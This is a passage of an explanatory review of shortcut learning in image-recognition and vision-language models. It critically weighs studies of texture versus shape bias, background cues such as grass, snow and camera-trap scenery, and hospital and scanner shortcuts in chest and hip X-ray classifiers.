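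The same network design could learn to use either texture or shape, so Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the preference for texture came from the training data. Geirhos told The Register, in *Object-recognition AI*, that a tyre pattern may be an easier cue for a car than the car's shape, which is larger and changes with the viewpoint. Some later work still treats the preference as part of the design. For example, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (Girija, 2026) attributes a strong built-in texture bias to convolutional networks.

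### Problems with the test pictures

Style transfer covers the whole picture with texture, including the white background around the object. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that this favours texture unfairly, because convolutional networks collect evidence from every position. Two other studies give this objection good support. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) gradually faded the texture out of the background, and shape bias rose in every model tested, reaching nearly 100% for one version of ResNet-50. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing the background texture raised an ordinary network's shape-bias score as much as training on stylised pictures did. A higher score therefore doesn't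 necessarily mean that a network has become better at recognising shape.

The textures also contained shapes. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues used pictures of many copies side by side, so the "bottle" texture showed many bottles with their outlines intact. Burgert and colleagues add that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. Geirhos and colleagues also tested pictures made by filling one object's silhouette with another object's texture instead of using style transfer. The networks' bias towards texture was weaker on these pictures, though Geirhos and colleagues thought them harder to interpret.

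*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people often disagreed about which texture a picture contained. When networks trained on ImageNet could answer with any ImageNet label, they matched the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%, so three quarters of their answers matched neither. This does not show up in the shape-bias score because the score is a ratio. A network that matches the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that matches them in 80% and 20%.

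Kim and colleagues made clearer pictures that each show one cue and measured how highly a network ranked the correct label. By this measure, texture accounted for 49% of ResNet-50's combined response to shape and texture, compared with 77% on the older pictures. But they used different categories for each cue, such as clocks for shape and strawberries for texture. The result therefore shows that ResNet-50 can use either cue when it is clear, but not which it would use for an animal with both. Girija's test gives a figure of 55% for ResNet-50. These figures depend too much on the pictures for any one of them to serve as a network's overall texture bias.

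### Preference and reliance

Even perfect cue-conflict pictures would measure only a network's preference, meaning which cue decides the label when two disagree. They wouldn't show whether the network's accuracy depends on that cue. Suppose a network gives "sheep" 3 points for woolly texture and 2 for a sheep's outline, and gives every other label at most 1 point for an ordinary photograph of a sheep. If it scores other animals in the same way, it chooses the label that matches the texture in every conflict, by 3 points to 2, and its shape bias is zero. Yet if the wool in an ordinary photograph is smoothed away, "sheep" still gets 2 points and every other label at most 1, so the network still labels the photograph correctly.

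Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs in the same 16 categories. They disrupted local shape by cutting each picture into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the squares, and disrupted only global shape by using a 3 × 3 grid instead. They smoothed fine texture with a filter that kept strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from written category names, with a button for pictures they could not make out.

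The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Local shape disrupted | Global shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.3 | 96.5 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 27.6 | 83.2 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 61.8 | 94.3 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 64.7 | 94.9 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
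| EfficientNet, also convolutional | 24.0 | 87.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP | 75.8 | 95.9 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy without fine texture, but only 28% when the pictures were cut into squares and shuffled to break up local shapes. A network that used only fine texture would have lost little accuracy from the shuffling, since each square keeps its texture. The better ResNet-50 kept 62% on the shuffled pictures. The two have the same design, so the gap comes from training, which for the better one included more varied distortions of the pictures. EfficientNet's results show that a modern training recipe doesn't always help.

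These results fit the BagNet results better than they may seem to, because the shuffled squares are about 37 pixels wide and nearly every 33-pixel patch would cross a cut. Both experiments suggest that older networks depended on structures a few dozen pixels across, such as an eye or a beak. The evidence no longer supports calling all such structures texture.

Shuffling also creates false edges where the squares meet. To check their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the edges from an 8 × 8 shuffle onto unshuffled pictures. The basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy on these pictures and 7% on the shuffled ones, so false edges could explain about half of the loss from shuffling. The researchers had also mostly chosen easy photographs, which a ResNet-50 had labelled confidently. Across all 1,000 ImageNet labels, the network kept an average of 62% of its accuracy with texture smoothed and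 24% with local shape disrupted. Texture mattered more here than in the 16-category test, perhaps because telling similar breeds apart requires surface detail. Local shape still mattered more than texture for 88% of the labels.

### Comparing equal amounts of damage

A larger loss may mean only that one alteration destroyed more information. Burgert and colleagues found that a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape.

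Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described each picture by hand-designed measurements and calculated how well these separated the 16 categories. Their measure of damage is

damage = 1 − *J*<sub>altered</sub> ÷ *J*<sub>original</sub>,

where *J* is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. They then compared blurring, which removes texture, with warping, which bends shapes, at equal levels of damage. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues had found.

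This reply shows that the earlier comparison was unfair, but it doesn't restore the original claim. Jiang and colleagues replaced shuffling with warping, which leaves no false edges and keeps neighbouring parts together. At one fixed setting, before any matching, four of the five networks lost more from blurring, so the new alterations may matter as much as the matching. Blurring also weakens fine outlines. A single curl of wool or blade of grass is a small shape, but many together form a texture, and some of the disagreement comes from where researchers draw the line between the two.

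They agree about colour. In both studies, every network lost less accuracy from greyscale conversion than from the removal of texture.

### Medical images and aerial photographs

That ranking holds only for everyday photographs. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on medical images and on aerial and satellite pictures. The medical networks depended more on colour, which carries diagnostic information in images of skin or stained tissue. Results varied between medical collections, however, and one consisted of X-rays that were already grey. The networks for aerial and satellite pictures lost the most from smoothing. A field's outline is not very distinctive from above, so its texture may be the best way to identify it.

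### Vision-language models

Training with language seems to make models rely more on shape. CLIP came closest to people in Burgert and colleagues' test, and *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift towards shape when language guides the training of a vision network. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues gave the original cue-conflict pictures to models that combine a vision network with a language model. When the models picked from a list of labels, most had a shape bias between 53% and 74%, well above ResNet-50 and well below people. Changing only the prompt moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%, with little effect on accuracy. The vision network must therefore have passed on information about both shape and texture, and a preference measured with one prompt is not a fixed property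 of the model. The exact percentages mean little, because the pictures still had the faults described above.

*BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) tested 26 such models on white silhouettes against black. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly named 84.6% of the objects in one set of ordinary photographs, but 17.1% from their silhouettes. The paper calls this drop a "Texture Bias Cliff", but the silhouettes lacked colour, background and inner contours as well as texture, and had also been shrunk. The size of the drop also varied widely. On a collection of thin objects, 16 openly available models averaged 47.5% with photographs and 46.5% with silhouettes. The experiment shows that many models from 2025 or earlier could not identify objects from outlines alone, but not which missing cue they needed.

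### What this means for grass

The suppression tests cannot show that a network relies on the grass around a sheep, because they altered the animal and its surroundings together. If smoothing a photograph of a sheep lowers the "sheep" score, the cause could be the loss of texture in the wool or in the grass. However, the BagNets show how a network could label an empty hillside "sheep". If each patch of grass counts as evidence for "sheep", enough patches can add up to that label even when there is no sheep in the picture.

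Green alone is a less likely explanation. When Burgert and colleagues removed shape and texture from everyday photographs, leaving only colour, their networks lost almost all their accuracy. However, that result is an average over many labels, and colour may still contribute alongside other features, as background colour did in Hermann and colleagues' Waterbirds experiments.

Finding out what a particular network uses would require leaving the sheep untouched and changing one property of the grass at a time, first turning it brown, then smoothing away the blades. If the score for "sheep" stayed high after both changes but fell when gravel replaced the field, the network would be relying on the background, but not on the green or the fine texture alone.

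## What happens when the background changes

Most researchers have changed the whole background rather than a single property of the grass. Some compared photographs of the same kinds of animal in different places. Others cut objects out of one picture and pasted them into another, which gives more control over what changes but damages the picture.

### Cows on a beach, animals at new sites

The cows in Geirhos and colleagues' preprint come from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona gave three photographs to Clarifai, a commercial labelling service. Clarifai's top five labels for cows in an alpine pasture included "cow", with 99% confidence. Its top five for cows on a beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". Clarifai labelled the third photograph, also by the sea, "mammal" but not "cow". As with Shane's sheep, these were different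 photographs, so more than the background may have changed, and "cow" could have been the sixth label.

The paper's main experiment gives much better evidence. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 photographs from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. A camera trap stays in one place and fires when it senses heat or movement, so its background hardly changes and no photographer chooses the view. They trained a network to name 15 kinds of animal, such as coyotes and bobcats, using pictures from ten of the sites. They then tested it on pictures the same ten cameras took on other days, and on pictures from nine new sites. It got 19.06% wrong at the familiar sites and 41.04% wrong at the new ones.

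If the scenery caused the extra errors, cropping the pictures tightly around the animals should have removed most of them. After cropping, the error rate was 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones. The gap halved, from 22 percentage points to 11, so by that measure the background seems to account for half of it. However, the ratio of the two error rates rose slightly, from 2.2 to 2.4.

The ratio is probably the better guide, because cropping also enlarges the animal and removes the need to find it, which would help at any site. Cropping removed 57% of the errors at familiar sites and 52% at new ones. If misleading scenery had been the main problem, cropping should have removed a larger share at the new sites.

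Cropping doesn't remove other differences between the sites. Some cameras used infrared and others a white flash, and the lighting and viewing angle varied. A rectangular crop also includes some of the ground. Each site had its own mix of species, so a network that could recognise a site from a strip of ground could guess the animal that usually appeared there. The experiment shows that networks do much worse in new places, but it can't show how much of this comes from the background.

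Training on four times as many photographs from the same sites raised accuracy on cropped animals at new sites only from 80.6% to 83.4%. Beery and colleagues also trained detectors, which draw a box around each animal. Detecting animals transferred to new sites better than identifying them. One detector's score, which counts both missed animals and false alarms, fell from 77 out of 100 at familiar sites to 70 at new ones. When it could use the best picture from each burst, it scored about 85 at familiar sites and 84 at new ones.

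### Swapping backgrounds in ImageNet

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, changed the background while keeping the object. They built ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad labels, such as dog, bird, insect and fish. They cut the object out of each test photograph and pasted it onto the background of another. In one version, the new background came from a photograph with the same label, so a bird stayed in a place where people photograph birds. In a second version, it came from a photograph with a random label. Both versions have the same rough edges and other traces of editing, so the researchers compared them with each other:

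background gap = accuracy on same-label backgrounds − accuracy on random backgrounds.

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly labelled 96.2% of the original photographs, 82.3% of those with same-label backgrounds and 76.3% of those with random backgrounds. The background gap is the difference between the last two figures, 6.0 points. Comparing the originals with the random backgrounds would overstate the gap at 19.9 points, because 13.9 of those points were lost even when the new background suited the label.

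The gap ranged from 6.0 to 13.6 points for five networks trained on ImageNet, and from 12.6 to 22.0 points for five trained on only the nine broad labels. Learning ImageNet's 1,000 labels might make a network rely more on the object, since two breeds of dog often share a background. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training networks on the same pictures with either 9 or 144 labels, but the finer labels narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points. Using more pictures made almost no difference, so the cause of the difference between the two groups remains unknown.

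Two of the paper's other figures are easy to misread. Xiao and colleagues write that their network required the background for 35% of photographs. They counted every photograph that the network labelled correctly in the original but incorrectly when the object was placed on a random background, so the total includes failures caused by the editing. They also found that 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made the network answer with the background's label. An object counted even if only one of the many backgrounds had this effect. Some backgrounds misled the network on many objects, though. One from an insect photograph made it label 52% of the objects that weren't insects as "insect".

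Training on pictures with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 points but lowered it on the originals. Retraining the last layer on balanced Waterbirds pictures involves a similar trade-off. Even without this training, more accurate networks lost less accuracy when the background was wrong, although they were also better at guessing the label from the background alone.

By 2025, strong models made few mistakes on the pictures with random backgrounds. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that a large CLIP model labelled 91.9% of these pictures correctly. When they replaced everything around the object with grey, accuracy rose to 95.2%, though they used the correct label to choose which cut-out to show the model.

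Matched pictures can also show how a background's influence moves through a network. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) ran a network on two versions of a picture, with and without a cue. They then replaced the internal numbers at the cue's position, one layer at a time, with those from the version without the cue. This undid most of the cue's effect on the output in early layers but not in later ones, because by then the influence had spread to other positions. A background can therefore affect the numbers that a network computes at the animal's position.

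### CounterAnimal and its selection effect

CLIP learned from captioned pictures on the web, so it may use different cues from a network trained on ImageNet. To find those cues, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test called CounterAnimal from animal photographs on iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They labelled the backgrounds by hand, measured one CLIP model's accuracy on each animal against each background, and kept the 45 animals for which accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the background that gave the highest accuracy in an easy group and those with the background that gave the lowest in a hard group.

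The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. Over all the animals, the gap in accuracy between backgrounds was 30.2 points, but this figure means little on its own because Wang and colleagues chose the photographs to produce a gap for this model. Their results for 20 other CLIP models are more informative, and these all had gaps of between 9.4 and 24.2 points.

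The table shows five of the 21 models. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-bigG are vision transformers, in order of increasing size. A vision transformer is a network that divides a picture into small squares, and the number after the slash is the width of each square in pixels. LAION-400M and LAION-2B are collections of about 400 million and 2 billion captioned pictures from the web, and DataComp-1B is a more carefully filtered collection. The last column shows the error rate in the hard group divided by the error rate in the easy group.

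| CLIP model and training data | Easy accuracy (%) | Hard accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (used to choose the photographs) | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 | 1.9 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI's own data | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 | 2.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 | 1.9 |

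Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and better data reduce the problem, while more data alone doesn't. This is true of the gap in percentage points, but the error ratio stays between about 1.5 and 2.1 for all 21 models and doesn't fall as they improve. Better models make fewer errors in both groups, in roughly the same proportion. A user who cares how often a model fails on a polar bear on grass has good reason to prefer a larger one, but the table doesn't show that its errors depend less on which group a photograph belongs to.

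Networks trained on ImageNet had smaller gaps than CLIP models. Wang and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that CLIP isn't always more robust. But a CLIP model's failures determined which photographs went into the test, so the result doesn't show that CLIP relies more on backgrounds in general. A test built from an ImageNet network's failures could have favoured CLIP.

### How much of the gap comes from the background

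A vulture photographed against the sky is usually flying, while one in a tree is perched, so the two groups of photographs can differ in the animal's pose as well as its surroundings, and perhaps in its size or how much of it is visible. If so, a model could do worse on the hard group without using the background.

Rubinstein and colleagues tested this by removing the background. They used a separate program to cut out the objects in each photograph, then put the animal on plain grey and enlarged it to fill the frame. For a large CLIP model, the gap fell from 15.0 points to 8.5. It should have vanished if the background had caused all of it. They had again used the correct label to pick the cut-out, but picking it without the label gave almost the same gap, 8.8 points.

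So the background explains at most about 6.5 of the 15 points, and possibly less, because enlarging the animals also removed differences in their size. With AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts an outline of the object as an extra input, the gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. But AlphaCLIP still receives the whole picture, so the grey version is a better test of removing the background.

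In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) used a different method and reached a much lower estimate. They hid regions of each picture and made a heatmap showing how much hiding each region weakened CLIP's match with a label. If the heatmap for a wrong answer fell mostly outside the object, they counted the error as background-driven. By this standard, the background drove 6.23% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.26% of those on hard ones.

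These percentages are shares of CLIP's errors. CLIP mislabelled 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, so background-driven errors affected about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones. They therefore account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates between the two sets. Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of the errors to confusion between animals that look alike, such as jaguars and cheetahs.

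The heatmap analysis probably underestimates the background's effect. Suppose a jaguar's coat adds 10 points to the "jaguar" score and 9 to the "cheetah" score, and the open grassland around it adds 2 more to "cheetah". The model labels the image "cheetah", by 11 points to 10. Hiding the cat would lower the "cheetah" score by 9 points and hiding the grass would lower it by only 2, so the heatmap would highlight the cat. Agarwal and colleagues would count this as a confusion between similar animals, even though the model would have labelled the jaguar correctly in a forest. A heatmap can show that most of the evidence for a wrong label came from the animal, but not whether a different background would have changed the label.

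The models and methods also differ, so the two estimates are not directly comparable, but both make it unlikely that the background causes most of the CounterAnimal gap. The removal test is stronger evidence for the size of the effect because Rubinstein and colleagues changed the background and measured the result.

### New backgrounds from an image editor

Agarwal and colleagues also built their own test, COVAR. They took 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 33 labels and used an image-editing model to put every object into 20 settings, including a desert, a kitchen and a railway track. A mid-sized CLIP model's accuracy was on average 23.78 percentage points lower on the resulting 33,000 pictures than on the original photographs.

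The loss of accuracy ranged from almost none for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes to more than 50 points for slugs, alligator lizards and water ouzels (birds that live by streams). CLIP had correctly labelled an original photograph of a water ouzel while relying on the water. Correct answers can therefore depend on the background too, and a count of background-driven errors leaves them out.

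The average loss doesn't measure reliance on the background alone, because the editing itself can lower accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues compared edited pictures with unedited ones, and on ImageNet-9 that comparison would have more than tripled ResNet-50's apparent loss. Today's image editors leave cleaner edges than the cutting and pasting of 2020, but they can change the object by mistake, even when told, as this one was, to leave it intact. A version that moved each object to a new setting of its usual kind would have shown how much the editing lowered accuracy.

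By the heatmap standard, the background drove 15.6% of the model's errors on these pictures, compared with 6.7% on CounterAnimal. The share rose to 33.9% when the researchers kept the object's surroundings but extended the picture outwards, so that the object took up less of it. After this change, the model labelled an elephant on a railway track a "freight car". The result fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks rely more on whatever takes up more of the picture. A distant sheep on a hillside is therefore harder to recognise than one that fills the frame.

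Changing the background affected all 18 CLIP-type models that Agarwal and colleagues tested in 2025. Their accuracy ranged from 47.9% to 65.2% with new backgrounds, and from 22.1% to 39.3% when the objects were also smaller. The largest models were usually more accurate, but the background still caused about 30% of their errors on small objects.

### Asking a model whether an object is there

Models that answer questions can make both of Shane's errors, answering "no" about a sheep that is there or "yes" about one that isn't, and these errors are easy to count. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) sorted photographs into four groups by whether they contained an object and whether they contained something that usually appears with it. For a fire hydrant, that might be a road.

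In their procedure, GPT-4, a language model, suggests up to 32 cues for each object. A detection program then ranks the photographs by how clearly they show each cue. For the photographs at the top and bottom of each ranking, the researchers ask the model they are testing three yes-or-no questions about the object. Finally, they report the cue with the largest difference between top and bottom, separately for photographs with and without the object.

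The table shows how often two models answered "yes" on photographs from COCO. GPT-4o-mini is from 2024, and Qwen3.5, the newest model in the study, is from February 2026.

| Photographs | GPT-4o-mini (%) | Qwen3.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Object with its usual cue | 88.0 | 96.9 |
| Object without the cue | 67.6 | 86.4 |
| Cue without the object | 11.2 | 6.8 |
| Neither | 1.4 | 0.3 |

Both models missed more objects when the usual cue was absent, and both reported objects that weren't there much more often when the cue was present. On ImageNet photographs, the rate of false sightings rose from 0.2% to 5.2% for GPT-4o-mini and from 1.9% to 18.8% for Qwen3.5, the newer model. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models, because they pick a different cue for each model.

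Picking the largest difference also inflates it. Suppose ten cues remain for an object, none of them affects the model's answers, and each ranking has 100 photographs at each end. By chance alone, the largest of the ten differences would be about 9 points for a model with GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy on photographs that contain the object, and about 6 points for one with Qwen3.5's. The measured differences were larger, at 20.4 and 10.5 points. Hosseini and colleagues also concluded that their results exceed chance, after comparing them with random rankings. But the true effect of a typical cue is probably a good deal smaller than the table suggests, especially for Qwen3.5.

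The photographs in the four groups also differ in more than the cue. A fire hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller, partly hidden or an unusual model. To get closer to a controlled comparison, the researchers deleted only the object's part of the picture before it reached the model's vision network. On COCO, Qwen2-VL, an earlier relative of Qwen3.5, still reported the missing object in 35.3% of pictures with the usual cue and 15.1% of pictures without it. Even on a completely black picture, it answered "yes" 5.5% of the time. Pictures with a part deleted are unlike anything in ordinary use, and the hole may reveal the object's outline, so the difference between 35.3% and 15.1% is more meaningful than either figure alone.

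The problem also appears without the language part of these models. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of a vision network alone and found that missing cues lowered the classifiers' accuracy by about 6 points, similar to the loss they had measured for the whole of Qwen2-VL on the same collection.

Telling a model to ignore the background did not help much. The researchers tried five kinds of prompt, including one that named the strongest cue, on three models, and a gap remained every time. Some prompts mainly changed how readily a model answered "yes". When told to focus on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds, LLaVA, an openly available model, found 91.2% of objects without their usual cue, up from 85.2%, but its false sightings when a cue was present rose from 12.5% to 24.6%. When asked to describe the picture first, it found fewer objects (72.0%) but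 also had fewer false sightings (5.6%).

### Questions chosen because a model got them wrong

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* covers a wider range of questions, but its scores are harder to interpret. The researchers started with 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures and kept the 11,225 that GPT-4o answered wrongly. GPT-4o then picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious correlation might explain, and human reviewers accepted 194 of these. For each one, the researchers generated pictures with and without the suspected cue. They kept the 124 questions for which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

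All 15 models tested in 2025 scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing on the 124 original questions. GPT-4o scored 15.3%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 27.4% and OpenAI's o3 29.0%, while the best two reached 37.9%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%.

GPT-4o's score is low by design, since every question began as one of its errors. The other models could have answered these questions correctly, so their low scores suggest that models from different companies share many of the same weaknesses. But a collection of one model's errors will also contain questions that are hard for other reasons, so the difference between scores on these questions and on ordinary ones overstates the effect of the cues. The third step, adding and removing the cue, gives firmer evidence that these cues can mislead a model. It can't show how often they do so in everyday use,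 because the researchers discarded the cases where the cue made little difference.

Backgrounds misled models in a minority of the collection's questions. In 37% of the questions, the most prominent thing in the picture misled them, and in another 33% it was an object that often accompanies the wrong answer, such as ski poles carried by someone walking.

Prompts seemed to work better here than in the tests by Hosseini and colleagues. When the researchers warned GPT-4o about spurious features and asked it to list them before answering, its score on the original questions rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, while its score on ordinary questions fell by about 2 points. Some of the gain may come from selecting the original questions by GPT-4o's errors, because almost any change to how it answers will correct some of those errors. Asking it to reason step by step, without the warning, raised the score to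 25.0%. But the warning also raised the scores of two models that had played no part in the selection, by about 14 points each, so selection is unlikely to explain all of the gain.

Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) had a much larger effect. The researchers trained two openly available models on generated pictures for most of the 124 correlations and tested them on correlations they had held back. Accuracy on the held-back original questions rose from 41.6% to 80.0% for Llama 3.2 and from 35.2% to 78.4% for Qwen2.5-VL. But accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.4% to 56.8% for Llama and from 81.2% to 67.2% for Qwen.

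*Escaping the SpuriVerse* suggests that the models learned to pay more attention to the whole scene, and that they lost accuracy elsewhere because they had been relying on shortcuts. But the models may instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, because every training picture contained something that pointed to a wrong answer. That would itself be a shortcut, which would work on similar questions but fail on ordinary ones, where the obvious answer is usually right. Adding ordinary questions to the training reduced both the gains and the losses, as we would expect under either explanation. A better test would use pairs of pictures in which the same cue is misleading in one and helpful in the other.

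### Tests of newer models

Related tests from the second half of 2026 covered newer models, but most didn't change the background. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (August 2026) describes cases in which models reported things that suited a scene but weren't in it. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash correctly said that such an object was absent. The paper suggests that more capable models can be more prone to this error because they infer more from the context. A few selected cases can't establish this, and the results for CLIP models suggest the opposite.

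*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (November 2026) tests models on pictures that break the usual associations between things. Most models identified an object's colour correctly only about 30% of the time. The models tested include GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of what the technology could do when the paper came out.

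In October, *Seeing is Believing* (2026) reported results for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each question is about one strange detail in a picture, such as the colour of a watermelon's flesh, and the choices are the correct answer and three wrong ones that fit common sense. Results varied far more between kinds of picture than between models, which is consistent with all three models having learned similar expectations from similar data.

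## Shortcuts that people do not notice

Anyone can see the grass, water or kitchen in a photograph. Medical images contain cues that are much harder to spot, such as which scanner took an X-ray, and some cues are invisible. A person checking the network may not know what to look for.

A network that can detect a cue doesn't necessarily use it. Researchers have demonstrated a shortcut if altering the cue, or breaking its link with the label, changes the network's outputs or accuracy. If they have shown only that the cue tracks the label, or that a network can detect it, they can only suspect a shortcut.

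### Pneumonia and the hospital

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so the hospital an X-ray came from was a strong cue to its label. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Mount Sinai X-rays were also labelled as pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

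The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network has an AUC of 1.

| Test patients | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana University's hospitals, not used in training | 0.815 |

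The network did no worse in Indiana than within either training hospital, so the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 does not show a failure to cope with new hospitals. The 0.931 is high because the test set mixed patients from both training hospitals. If we pick a random patient with pneumonia and a random patient without it from that set, about 73% of the time the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. A rule that used only the hospital, and not the X-rays, would rank all of those pairs correctly. It would be right half the time when both patients came from the same hospital. Zech and colleagues tested such a rule, and its AUC was 0.861.

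To test whether the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia, the researchers took 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and NIH and varied how the pneumonia cases were split between them, keeping the overall rate at 5%. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from these two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 for the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The rise shows that the network used the hospital as a shortcut, but the fall is less certain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases.

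The study is best known for its finding about the metal token that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right. The finding came from a separate network, which the researchers had trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both training hospitals, and heatmaps highlighted the token. But when the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would have left many other clues. The study showed that the pneumonia network used information about the hospital, but it is only suspected that the network used the token.

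Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency ones without error in 6,254 pictures. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's pictures had inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they went through the pictures by hand.

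### COVID-19 and the source of the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, developers had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients, so many combined a new collection of positive pictures with an older collection of negative ones. Any consistent difference between the collections then predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt detectors of this kind. Their first dataset combined a repository of 408 X-rays, taken from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 from NIH. For the second, they took both positive and negative pictures from the Valencia region of Spain, hoping to reduce the differences.

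DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on new pictures from the same dataset, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on pictures from the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so one network lost about half of its advantage over guessing and the other lost more than half.

Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the picture. The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's probability of COVID-19 for the negative one rose from about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive one, it fell only from 99.995% to 98.7%, so the network still labelled it positive based on other evidence in the image. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect in both cases. The swaps showed that the network relied on the markers, which the heatmaps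 alone could not have shown.

An AUC of 0.70 or 0.76 at new hospitals may still depend partly on shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could detect a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body, at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both places, a shortcut based on it will still work in an external test. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of disease. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the remaining performance came from these shared cues.

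The team rebuilt the detectors from published instructions because the developers had not released the models themselves. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team audited hundreds of versions and found that the network's design made little difference. They recommended that each institution contribute both positive and negative cases.

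*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* gives some support to this emphasis on data. It tested whether specific properties of a picture could separate positive cases from negative ones. Sharpness and contrast separated them in COVIDx, an early collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of the three, BIMCV, also supplied the positive pictures in the second dataset that DeGrave and colleagues used. A collection without a particular link can therefore still cause problems when a developer combines it with pictures from elsewhere.

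### Hip fractures and hospital routine

A marker is easy to edit, but nobody knows which pixels to change to disguise a scanner. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by selecting test patients instead of editing images. They had 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture. They paired each X-ray of a fracture in the test set with one that showed no fracture, matching the patients on more and more details.

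| Details matched | AUC |
|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient details, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All patient details, plus scanner, department and other hospital details | 0.52 |

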